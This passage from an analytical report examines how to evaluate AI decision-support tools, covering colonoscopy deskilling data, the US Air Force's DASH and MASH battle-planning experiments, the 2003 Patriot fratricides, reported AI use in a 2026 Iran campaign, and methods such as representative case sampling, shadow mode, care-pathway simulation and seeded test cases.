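It is much less clear whether this was a loss of skill. Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that the patients before and after the software's introduction might have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the centres' workload had also risen sharply. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the software, and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use.

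The colonoscopies done *with* the software support the critics to some extent. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before anyone had it. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, we would expect doctors with helpful software to do at least as well as before. Something else may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. Alternatively, the doctors' own searching may have become worse, and the software only partly made up for it.

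Three months is also a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. The doctors may have paid less attention on days without the software because they had got used to its help. That would still harm patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

A better study would include similar doctors who never received the software and test everyone without it at regular intervals. The veterans' hospitals had suitable control groups, but Dominitz and colleagues say the software's effect on doctors' skill without it is undetermined. A quarter of the 124 doctors they surveyed worried about relying on the software too much.

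How much a loss would matter depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose it adds 8 points to the detection rate when it is on, and regular use takes 6 points off the rate when it is off. If doctors use it in a share *u* of colonoscopies, the overall change is

*8 × u − 6 × (1 − u)*

The two effects cancel out when *u* is 6/14, or about 43%. At 80% use, overall detection rises by 5.2 points, and at 30% use it falls by 1.8. If the Polish result reflects a lasting effect of the software, a hospital with one device shared between several rooms could therefore have a lower detection rate than a hospital with none.

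## Applying the checks to military planning experiments

In September 2025 the US Air Force judged 97% of one AI tool's battle plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans that military staff wrote. The experiment was the third in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Its director has discussed its limitations in some detail, so outsiders can apply most of the checks without seeing the data.

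### What the Air Force tested

The tools are for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH experiment in 2025 dealt with one of those 13 kinds.

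DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes a two-week experiment in which programmers from private companies and the Air Force write software in an unclassified office in Las Vegas while battle managers try it out and suggest changes. The battle managers first run a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, as a baseline, and later work through similar scenarios with the new software.

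DASH-1, held in April 2025, focused on deciding what action to take towards an object, from attacking it to resupplying it. Four company teams and one military team worked with American and Canadian battle managers, according to a release from Joint Base San Antonio. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, in the Air Force's first analysis, staff with AI made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions, while the software made errors about as often as people did.

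In July, six companies and an Air Force team built tools for DASH-2 to choose the best available weapon for a target. The scenario was an attack on enemy territory, and the options included aircraft, Navy destroyers, Army missile defence batteries and cyber operations. DASH-3, held in September, required complete plans, known as courses of action. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship.

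The Air Force measured the speed, number and quality of the answers, and reported quality as the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid". The public accounts of DASH-3 don't report the scoring rules, the number of plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. A plan that would have killed its crew and a plan that left out a refuelling stop may therefore count as equally invalid.

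The successor, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), took place in May 2026 and linked three of the decisions together, with software from different companies handling each one. Members of the Space Force took part alongside Air Force staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind both series, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was "ongoing" but early trends again showed much faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July 2026, and its scenarios included rules of engagement that changed partway through. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's Air Force article describing those scenarios, reports no scores.

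### Speed and quality in DASH-2

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, gave reporters the best-known figures from DASH-2. The AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that AI was 400 times as fast.

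That figure is the ratio of options per minute. The time to the first set of answers fell by a factor of 120, and Ohlund described the recommendations as 16 times faster. The human baseline also varies between accounts. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager said the process had taken his team about ten minutes.

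These ratios may not measure how much sooner a commander could act, because somebody has to check the options. If a battle manager needs one minute to check each of the ten options, the process takes just over ten minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as the staff's 16 minutes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Even at ten seconds each, reading 300 solutions would take 50 minutes. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager could read only the first few, but then the rest add little and the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

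Officials also gave different accounts of the quality of the AI's plans. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. But the official article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

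These accounts can all be true. If people also got three answers in ten wrong, the software matched them and still produced many bad plans. Without the human error rate for DASH-2, "on par" could describe a good tool or a poor one, and in DASH-3 the staff did poorly. The figure above 90% is a forecast of what a corrected tool would have scored.

The commander of the squadron that hosts DASH said some of the errors occurred because the Air Force hadn't given the tools weather data, which a person would consider automatically. A deployed tool with a weather feed might therefore do better than the tools did in the testbed. But subtle errors are the ones a tired battle manager is most likely to miss.

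### What the 97% and the 48% compare

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while the staff took about 19 minutes. It also says the AI was "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave almost two minutes, so the two speed figures probably measure different things.

The 97% describes plans that the software generated, but a buyer of decision support needs to know how often staff succeed when they use the software. In the 2023 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. Battle managers might likewise reject good plans, or they might catch the 3% that were bad. Henley's DASH-2 article mentions final demonstrations that compared people with and without the tools, so the Air Force may well have data on this.

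In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the comparison was hard on the staff. Most had trained for air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Before the experiment, the staff received about 20 pages of documents, including tables of missile statistics. Ohlund noted that the computer "does not forget", whereas many of the staff forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

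The best tool's developer had also prepared its inputs by converting the spreadsheets to a common format and translating the written briefing into something the software could use. The next table gives the probable effect of each condition and whether that condition would also occur in war. The entries are judgements, since nobody has published a measurement of any of these effects.

| Condition in DASH-3 | Probable effect on the scores | In war |
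|---|---|---|
| Problems outside the staff's normal training | Lowered the human score | Likely at times, because wars produce unfamiliar problems |
| About 20 pages of new briefing | Lowered the human score | Likely, though staff would already know much of the material |
| Deliberate time pressure | Lowered the human score | Likely |
| Unclassified stand-ins for the usual networks and data | Lowered the human score, unclear for the tools | Unlikely, unless the usual networks fail |
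| Data prepared by the developer | Raised the best tool's score | Unlikely for reports that arrive during the fighting |
| Weather effects announced by a person | Unclear | No |

The 48% may therefore be a fair estimate of how a crew would do in the first hours of an unfamiliar crisis, but it is a poor guide to how a crew would do the work it trained for, with its own equipment. The 97% depends more on preparation that is hard to repeat in war, when information arrives late, contradicts other reports or comes from an enemy trying to deceive. Because these conditions were all present together, nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the 49-point gap each one explains.

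### Choosing the best of six tools

The Air Force compared typical human performance with that of the best of the six companies' tools, chosen after the test. The winning tool's score usually exaggerates its quality, because it partly reflects luck.

If all six tools were equally good and produced valid plans 80% of the time, their scores on 30 plans each would still differ by chance, and the highest would average about 89%. With 100 plans each, it would average about 85%. Luck of this size can't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but an organisation that bought the winner should expect a lower score on new problems. It should also ask how the other five did. Ohlund said the "best in machine-class" tools reached 97%, so some of the others may have done worse than the staff.

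The missing sample sizes are a limited problem for the comparison. If the staff's 48% came from 12 valid plans out of 25, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so even the upper end, about 68%, would be far below 97%. But plans by the same crew for the same problem often share a mistake, so 25 of them would be weaker evidence than 25 independent plans.

The team also reported no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), but how much this shows depends heavily on sample size. If a tool produces none in 100 plans, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. The software also worked from a fixed set of documents that people had checked, which makes false outputs less likely. Plans can also contain errors other than hallucinations, and even the best tool's plans were invalid 3% of the time.

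### One step of 13

Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step were right 97% of the time and a mistake at any step ruined the plan, only about 67% of plans (0.97¹³) would be usable. The share could be higher because people may catch mistakes at later steps, but the score for a single step still can't be used as a score for the whole process.

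The same applies to time. If a staff spends 60 minutes on a plan, 19 of them writing options, software that writes the options in one minute cuts the total to 42 minutes. This saves 30%, provided checking the software's options doesn't add work elsewhere.

MASH is more informative here because it joined three steps, but its published evidence on speed is mostly a comment from one participant. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six (Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). By then the team had also had a week's practice. If practice alone had doubled their speed, the tool would account for a gain of two and a half to three times. Practice could also inflate the tool's apparent benefit in DASH whenever the run without AI comes first.

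Developers sat directly behind the operators during MASH and changed the software in response to their complaints. This is a sensible way to build a product, but staff working at night in a headquarters will have no developer to ask. The operators also acted as expert evaluators of tools they had helped to design, which may have made them more forgiving or better at spotting flaws.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said her trust in AI grew during the experiment even though some outputs were only "about 80% solutions". That sounds like reasonable calibration, but it is one quotation in an official article, and her trust grew over days when she was not under fire. The War Zone describes older tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he thought it would endanger him. Participants in a sprint held to try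 out new software have much less reason to switch it off.

### What carries over from DASH

Several claims about what *can* happen pass these checks. Programmers working next to battle managers can build a planning aid in two weeks. With well-prepared data, the best of these aids can produce mostly valid plans for a problem that many of the staff found overwhelming. MASH showed that software from different companies can work in one chain. It also seems safe to expect that software in a real headquarters would draft options faster than people, because the difference in speed is too large for any likely change in conditions to reverse it.

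The results don't support the claims that AI generally plans better than trained staff, that half of what those staff produce is unusable, or that headquarters will reach decisions 90% faster. Ohlund was more cautious than the headlines, and said none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

It will be harder to draw conclusions from tests of the next generation of tools. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them that hold less well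 for agents. For example, testers assume that units will use the same system that was tested, but an agent with a memory of earlier work may behave differently a week later, even without a software update.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave in the field. They think testers could still support narrower claims, such as one limited to a defined type of mission, with an expiry date for the evidence. Their review covers methods and doesn't test any agents. They leave how well people can supervise agents to later work.

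### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and the crew can fire on its advice or let it fire automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot who believed he was being targeted fired at a Patriot radar, without injuring anyone.

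The British board of inquiry's report on the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, described several failures. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic. They thought a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide.

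The board also criticised the training of Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to the threats in Iraq or to recognising false alarms. In the Hornet's case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. One suspected source of such false tracks was interference between Patriot radars placed close together, which wouldn't show up in a test of a single battery.

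In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system built for heavy missile attacks. Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, making almost a third of its missile warnings wrong. A habit of firing early, suited to heavy missile attacks, was dangerous when coalition flights far outnumbered missiles.

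Part of the failure lay in how the Army responded to its test results. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, wrote that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but that neither the software nor the crews' procedures had dealt with the problem adequately.

The inquiries started from a few deaths and looked for their causes, so they can't show how often crews wrongly trusted Patriot. A crew with perfectly calibrated trust might also have fired at the Tornado, given a silent transponder, no outside information and a minute to decide.

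### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States used AI much more widely in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The public evidence about how well the AI worked is mostly statements by people with a stake in the answer.

The most specific official claim, reported by Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, is that AI tools helped protect aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that the tools had been giving aircrews and drone operators intelligence about threats since the first day. The tools converted top secret information to a lower classification and delivered it in two or three seconds, work that would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the Air Force had data indicating that this had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days.

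The time saving is plausible and would be easy to verify from computer logs. The number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish because it depends on how many Iran would have shot down without the tool. A pilot who turns away from a missile battery that never existed will come home safely, so if the Air Force counts every warning followed by a safe return as a saved aircraft, false warnings will make the tool look better. Crews may also have had other warnings, and Conley's public testimony did not compare these flights with similar ones that lacked the tool.

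Several unnamed sources familiar with the operations told CNN that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has publicly demonstrated Maven, software that finds potential targets and passes them to military leaders for consideration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

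Hegseth's statement is about authority, but a commander may approve every strike and still rely heavily on the software, like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator. To find out whether this happened in Iran, investigators would need to know how often commanders rejected suggested targets, how long they spent on each suggestion, and whether they rejected the right ones. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning fits the laboratory evidence on automation bias, but it isn't a measurement of what commanders did.

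Much of the political debate concerns an American strike that hit an Iranian school. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had been partly at fault. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, a report by the Iranian agency Mehr News, quotes a senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for certain. Her remark conflicts with what CNN's sources said about the campaign in general. Neither account shows whether AI contributed to this strike. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

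### Why the record is hard to learn from

In the Patriot inquiries, there was no doubt that the computer had been wrong, because the British and American forces knew exactly which aircraft they had lost and who was in them. Investigators of a bombing campaign often lack this certainty, because the attacker may never learn who was inside a building it hit in enemy territory. Undetected mistakes then look the same in the records as correct targets, so an accuracy figure based on those records will be too high.

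Commanders also can't learn what would have happened if they had rejected a recommendation. They could compare similar decisions made with and without AI, but units facing the greatest danger may receive the tools first and suffer more losses because of that danger. Tactics, weapons and the enemy's defences change from week to week, so comparing the beginning and end of a campaign has the same problem as comparing the months before and after a hospital buys new software.

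Secrecy denies outsiders most of the information they could use to correct for these problems. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that security restrictions make it difficult to assess how mature military planning systems are. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew when a tool fails could make it fail. But the Air Force hasn't named the companies in DASH either, so if the Pentagon published an error rate for a planning tool used in Iran, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the tool that scored 97% in Las Vegas.

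## Designing better studies before deployment

Military headquarters and hospitals can learn a lot before deployment if they build their tests around the parts of the job most likely to change the result. They need such tests because a headquarters can't start a war, and a hospital shouldn't expose patients to a new tool, just to find out how often staff follow bad advice.

### Sampling cases as well as people

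Researchers who want a result to hold for nurses in general know they need to sample nurses, but they are often less careful about choosing the cases those nurses judge, and may write a dozen themselves. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called this a "double standard", according to *Keep it real*. His alternative, representative design, is to draw the cases from the situations to which the result should apply, in their natural mixture. The underlying rule, according to Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), is that researchers may generalise only to circumstances or objects they have sampled.

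Using few cases also wastes participants. Suppose the benefit of advice varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between cases with a standard deviation of 20. If everyone judges every case, these two sources of variation give the average benefit a standard error of

*√(10² / number of people + 20² / number of cases)*

With 200 people and 10 cases, the standard error is 6.4 points, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 20 people and 100 cases, the standard error is 3 points and the margin is about 6. Both designs collect 2,000 judgements, but the second is about twice as precise because it has more cases.

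To choose cases for a study, a welfare office could draw 100 of last year's claims at random, including any with missing pages. Sampling also preserves the links between facts. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies Brunswik's idea of sampling cases from the real environment to the written patient cases that researchers use to test symptom-checking apps. Older people have a higher risk of certain diseases, but if a researcher varies age independently of everything else, this link disappears and participants may decide differently. The paper cites an experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which people used different strategies for natural cases than for systematically varied ones.

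Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and the thing it signals, according to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer guessing someone's age. The ecological validity of a cue such as grey hair is its correlation with the person's real age. Its correlation with the observer's guess is called cue utilisation, and the two correlations can differ.

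Today "ecological validity" usually refers to how closely a study's conditions resemble real work. Araujo, Davids and Passos (2007) objected to this usage in *Ecological validity, representative design, and correspondence between experimental task constraints*, after other researchers applied the term to a driving simulator that reproduced behaviour on real roads.

Brunswik's older sense of "ecological validity" is useful for testing decision support. Suppose a system labels half its advice "high confidence" and half "low confidence", and at work 95% of the high-confidence advice and 60% of the low-confidence advice is right. The label's ecological validity is its correlation with whether the advice is right, which is about 0.42. If an experimenter attaches the labels at random, the correlation is zero. Participants who get feedback will then learn to ignore the label, which would be a mistake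 at work. Using the system's real labels would fix this, even on a plain web page, but replicating the workplace perfectly with random labels would not.

Representative samples contain few rare events, but samples enriched with them may change how people search. One solution is to use a representative set of cases to measure workload and false alarms, and an enriched set to compare displays.

### Choosing what must be realistic

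No test can copy everything about a job, but Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2023), in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, think it is enough to reproduce the essentials of the decision and provide the information and tools that clinicians would expect. For reading chest X-rays, the information includes the patient's complaint, and the tools include software for zooming in on the image.

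The essential features of a study depend on the claim it is meant to support. A designer can start by listing what would give someone at work a reason to follow, check or reject the advice, then keep the items that bear on the claim. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Claim to test | Must resemble the job | Can be simpler |
|---|---|---|
| One display leads to fewer mistakes than another | The cases, the system's errors and the time per case | The room and the equipment |
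| Staff will notice when the system fails | How rarely it fails, the other tasks and the length of the shift | The appearance of the workplace |
| Staff will overrule the system when they know better | Information the system lacks, and the steps needed to overrule it | The length of the shift |

The middle column omits visual realism, although it can matter when the task is visual. A virtual field hospital could have convincing wounds, smoke and screaming, but let the participant treat one casualty at a time, with no queue, and reject advice by pressing a button. The scene may be frightening, but the participant has plenty of time to check the advice and loses nothing by doing so. A text-only task with 30 casualties waiting and a clock running would probably be a better guide to reliance on advice in a real emergency.

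*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a task that keeps the moral difficulty of triage but simplifies the setting. In a pandemic scenario, experts used a computer program to send patients home, to a general ward or to intensive care, weighing medical and ethical guidelines against their own values and the available resources. The researchers argue that a toy task might lack this moral complexity. Because they ordered the patients so that dilemmas would arise, the task can show how experts handle dilemmas but not how often a hospital will face them.

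### Long runs with few failures

Lyell and colleagues tested their approach on 34 medical students in their last two years of training. Each student diagnosed nine patients from a short description and a chest X-ray. They received no advice for three patients, correct advice for three and incorrect advice for three. The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Students were right in 60% of cases without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice.

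This is reasonable evidence that wrong advice *can* mislead people with some medical training. But half the advice was wrong, and the researchers had told students that the system was occasionally incorrect and to always double-check it. The 49% is therefore a poor forecast for a product that fails once in 100 cases, whose users would have far less reason to be suspicious.

A more informative test would use a long run of cases with few failures. For instance, 40 staff could each judge 300 cases, three of which contain a genuine error by the system. At 30 seconds per case, this would take each person two and a half hours, which the researchers could spread over a week. The study would yield 120 responses to wrong advice, three from each person.

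Those 120 responses carry less information than 120 responses from different people, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another. If responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number of independent responses is

*120 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2) = 86*

With a sample of 86, the margin of error is at most about 11 percentage points either way. Researchers should also analyse the first failure separately, since people who notice it may be more alert afterwards. They should place it early for some participants and late for others to see whether a longer period of good advice makes people less careful.

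Participants shouldn't know when failures will come or how many there will be, but they should get whatever warning staff would get at work. Withholding a warning that appears in the product's training course would make over-reliance look worse than it is.

Studies should measure more than whether participants agree with the advice. Lyell and colleagues trace the effects of advice from the information a clinician receives to the decision, the treatment and the patient's health. Researchers can't measure changes in patients' health in a simulation, but they can record the diagnosis, the planned treatment, the time taken, the resources used and the mental effort. A tool that leaves every diagnosis unchanged may still be worth buying if it halves the time clinicians take. If participants have other duties during the test, researchers can also measure whether those suffer.

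### Varying a suspected modifier

If every participant works under the same light load, the results can't show whether AI advice would help busy staff. To test this, researchers can randomly assign both workload and access to the advice.

| | Without advice | With advice | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Heavy workload | 65% | 68% | 3 points |

A heavy workload reduces the benefit by 7 points, from 10 to 3. An experiment that tested only the conditions in the first row would have produced an estimate more than three times the expected benefit on a busy ward.

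If each person takes part in only one of the four conditions, a study needs four times as many people to measure the 7-point difference as precisely as the average benefit. Having each person work under both loads usually reduces the number needed, although practice or tiredness may then affect the second session.

The workloads tested must also span the range found in the job, so the designer should measure the real load first. If nurses look after 12 patients, an experiment comparing two with six does not show the hospital what would happen at 12. Case difficulty is easier to vary. Lyell and colleagues suggest building groups of scenarios that are equivalent except for one feature, such as complexity.

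Stakes are harder to reproduce in a study, because neither a bonus nor a supervisor's questions can match the possibility of a patient's death. The part of the claim that depends on stakes cannot be settled without evidence from live work.

Researchers can vary only a few features at once, because five features with two levels each produce 32 combinations. The best features to vary are those that could change the organisation's decision. If the tool would be worth buying at any plausible workload, there is little reason to vary workload.

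### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, also called silent evaluation, the system runs on live cases but its output stays hidden from the people making the decisions. A hospital might do this with a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For a month, the program reads every patient's records as they arrive and stores its warnings in a file, while doctors and nurses work as before.

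In shadow mode, the hospital learns how the program performs on its own patients, at the true base rate and with its own faulty data. If a laboratory feed arrives six hours late, the warnings will be late too. If the program produces 600 warnings in 30 days, staff can expect 20 a day, and checking them will take an hour a day at three minutes each. A month in shadow mode could have shown how many photographs the eye-screening program would reject in the Thai clinics before any patient had to make a second journey.

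To measure the accuracy of sepsis warnings that are hidden from treating staff, clinicians later have to establish which patients had sepsis. They should check a random sample of patients without a warning as well as those with one, or they will find the false alarms but not the missed cases. Because the hidden warnings can't change anyone's treatment, the results are easier to interpret than those of the same comparison after deployment. The hospital also needs to decide in advance who will look at the hidden output and what they will do if it shows that a patient is in danger.

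Shadow mode gives no evidence of how people will respond to the advice, because nobody sees it. If the program flagged 20 patients hours before staff recognised their sepsis, the hospital couldn't claim that it would have helped all 20. In the kidney trial, doctors who were initially wrong adopted fewer than half of the correct suggestions. Nurses with 20 warnings a day might respond to an even smaller share, or might gradually stop looking for sepsis themselves. To estimate how many of the warnings its staff would act on, the hospital needs to study people using the program.

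### Simulating the care pathway

A tool can also improve a decision without improving outcomes. A warning that a patient needs intensive care is of limited use if no bed is free. To study such effects, researchers can build a computer model of a care pathway, the route patients take through appointments, tests and treatment. They add the tool to the model and observe how waiting times, costs or deaths change.

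Suppose a clinic can scan 20 patients a day and doctors refer 18. A new program would flag six more patients a day. If doctors referred all six, the queue would grow by four patients a day and reach 120 after 30 working days, which is six days' worth of scans. The program might find more disease but delay the diagnosis of everyone in the queue.

If doctors followed only half of the new flags, there would be 21 referrals a day and 30 people waiting after the same period. If they followed less than a third, there would be no lasting queue in this simple model. The researcher has to supply the share of advice that staff follow, because simulation, like shadow mode, can't reveal it. But simulation does show which shares would lead to a lasting queue. If a study with real doctors finds that they follow between 50% and 80% of the flags, the clinic knows it needs more scanning capacity even without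 a precise figure.

Few researchers simulate the wider pathway when studying clinical decision support. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports a search that found at least 886 studies on developing or evaluating such systems over three decades, of which fewer than 3% (at most 26) included such a simulation. Most of the simulations appeared after 2019, and the search took place in May 2023, so the number has probably grown. The simulations often covered patient outcomes, service operations and cost-effectiveness, but lacked staff outcomes such as burnout.

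In some of these studies, researchers also used the simulation to adjust the system, for instance to find the warning threshold that gave the best results. This is sensible if the model is accurate, but if it isn't, the system will be tuned to conditions that differ from those in the real hospital.

### The trial with British military medics

In October 2025, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government agency, ran a trial in which British military medics triaged simulated casualties, deciding whom to treat first. The trial used methods from In the Moment, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The programme investigates whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI that shares their priorities.

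Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* how its software imitates a person's priorities. A language model scores each option on an attribute, such as how strongly the option favours casualties from the medic's own unit. A formula then selects the option whose score is closest to that of the medic being imitated. If three options score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the medic's score is 0.8, the software chooses the third.

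Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the British procedure. Researchers measured the medics' priorities with scenarios, first on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. The scenarios had no correct answer. A medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and a victim, or decide whether to favour someone from a similar military background. The medics then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate to them. Participants learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own.

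The participants were the most realistic part of the study. They included members of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces. The moral conflicts also resembled those of a real mass-casualty incident. But the casualties and the lead medic were artificial, and a bad choice could not kill anyone.

Concealing the AI kept the medics' opinions of AI from influencing their answers. DARPA had planned something similar from the start. Triage professionals would compare decisions without knowing whether they came from an AI matched to human priorities, an AI without information about those priorities, or a human (DARPA, 2022).

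Medics in the field would normally know that they were handing a decision to software, which may greatly affect their willingness to delegate. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions. A future trial could tell a random half of the medics that the lead medic was an AI and the other half that it was a person. The difference between the groups would measure this effect, although one group would still be deceived.

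The design also can't measure over-reliance, because there were no correct answers. A medic who unfairly favours casualties from their own unit may well trust an AI with the same bias. Delegating a decision to an AI also hands over more control than using it for decision support.

Dstl's account, published in March 2026, contains no results. The closest available figures come from the American side of the programme, where McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, for *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions matched their own priorities more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. However, when participants had to choose between a matched AI and a baseline AI, they chose the matched one 85%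 of the time.

These results are compatible, since a small but consistent difference in trust can decide most choices between two options. Medics had to pick one of the two AIs even if they would rather have delegated to neither, so the 85% doesn't mean that they would delegate 85% of their decisions.

The American team also checked whether people's desktop answers predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality scenario. It reports that the answers predicted the order of treatment and decisions about evacuation, among other things. This check is worth copying because it tests whether the simple task measures what the researchers think it does, although the virtual-reality scenario is still a simulation.

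Smith and colleagues ran a related pilot study with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI's decision matched the participant's own. The effect was in the same direction among laypeople and medics, which gives some reason to expect the same among British medics. The two studies used different measures, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

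### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their workplace only if researchers describe the study in enough detail. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers small, early trials of clinical AI in live care, but most of it suits simulations too. Researchers should describe the users and their training, the version of the system, how it displayed its output and where it fitted into the work. They should also report how often users departed from its recommendations and why, any significant errors, and any changes to the system during the study.

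*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers randomised trials in any field. It says that authors should state the scope of their claim, including the organisation and the AI set-up, and what further evidence would justify a broader claim. It notes that studies often fail to report the prompts and settings, the interface design and departures from the original plan. It also warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI, which would make the tested system look less useful than it is.

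It also sets a stricter statistical standard for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The American medics' results would meet this standard, but the civilians' result, with a p-value of 0.02, would not. Dstl's public account of the British trial gives the places, month and procedure, but not the number of medics or the AI model.

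## Measuring decisions in live operation

A simulation can't show how people treat advice when a mistake will harm someone, so researchers have to study real work. They can insert test cases into it, decide at random who receives the advice, or use an accident, such as a software fault, as a natural experiment.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is an artificial case with a known answer that researchers place in the normal flow of work. Airports use seeded cases in threat image projection. As security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. The screener decides whether there is a threat and then learns that it was a test.

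*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require threat image projection. The system shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how many threats they catch. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

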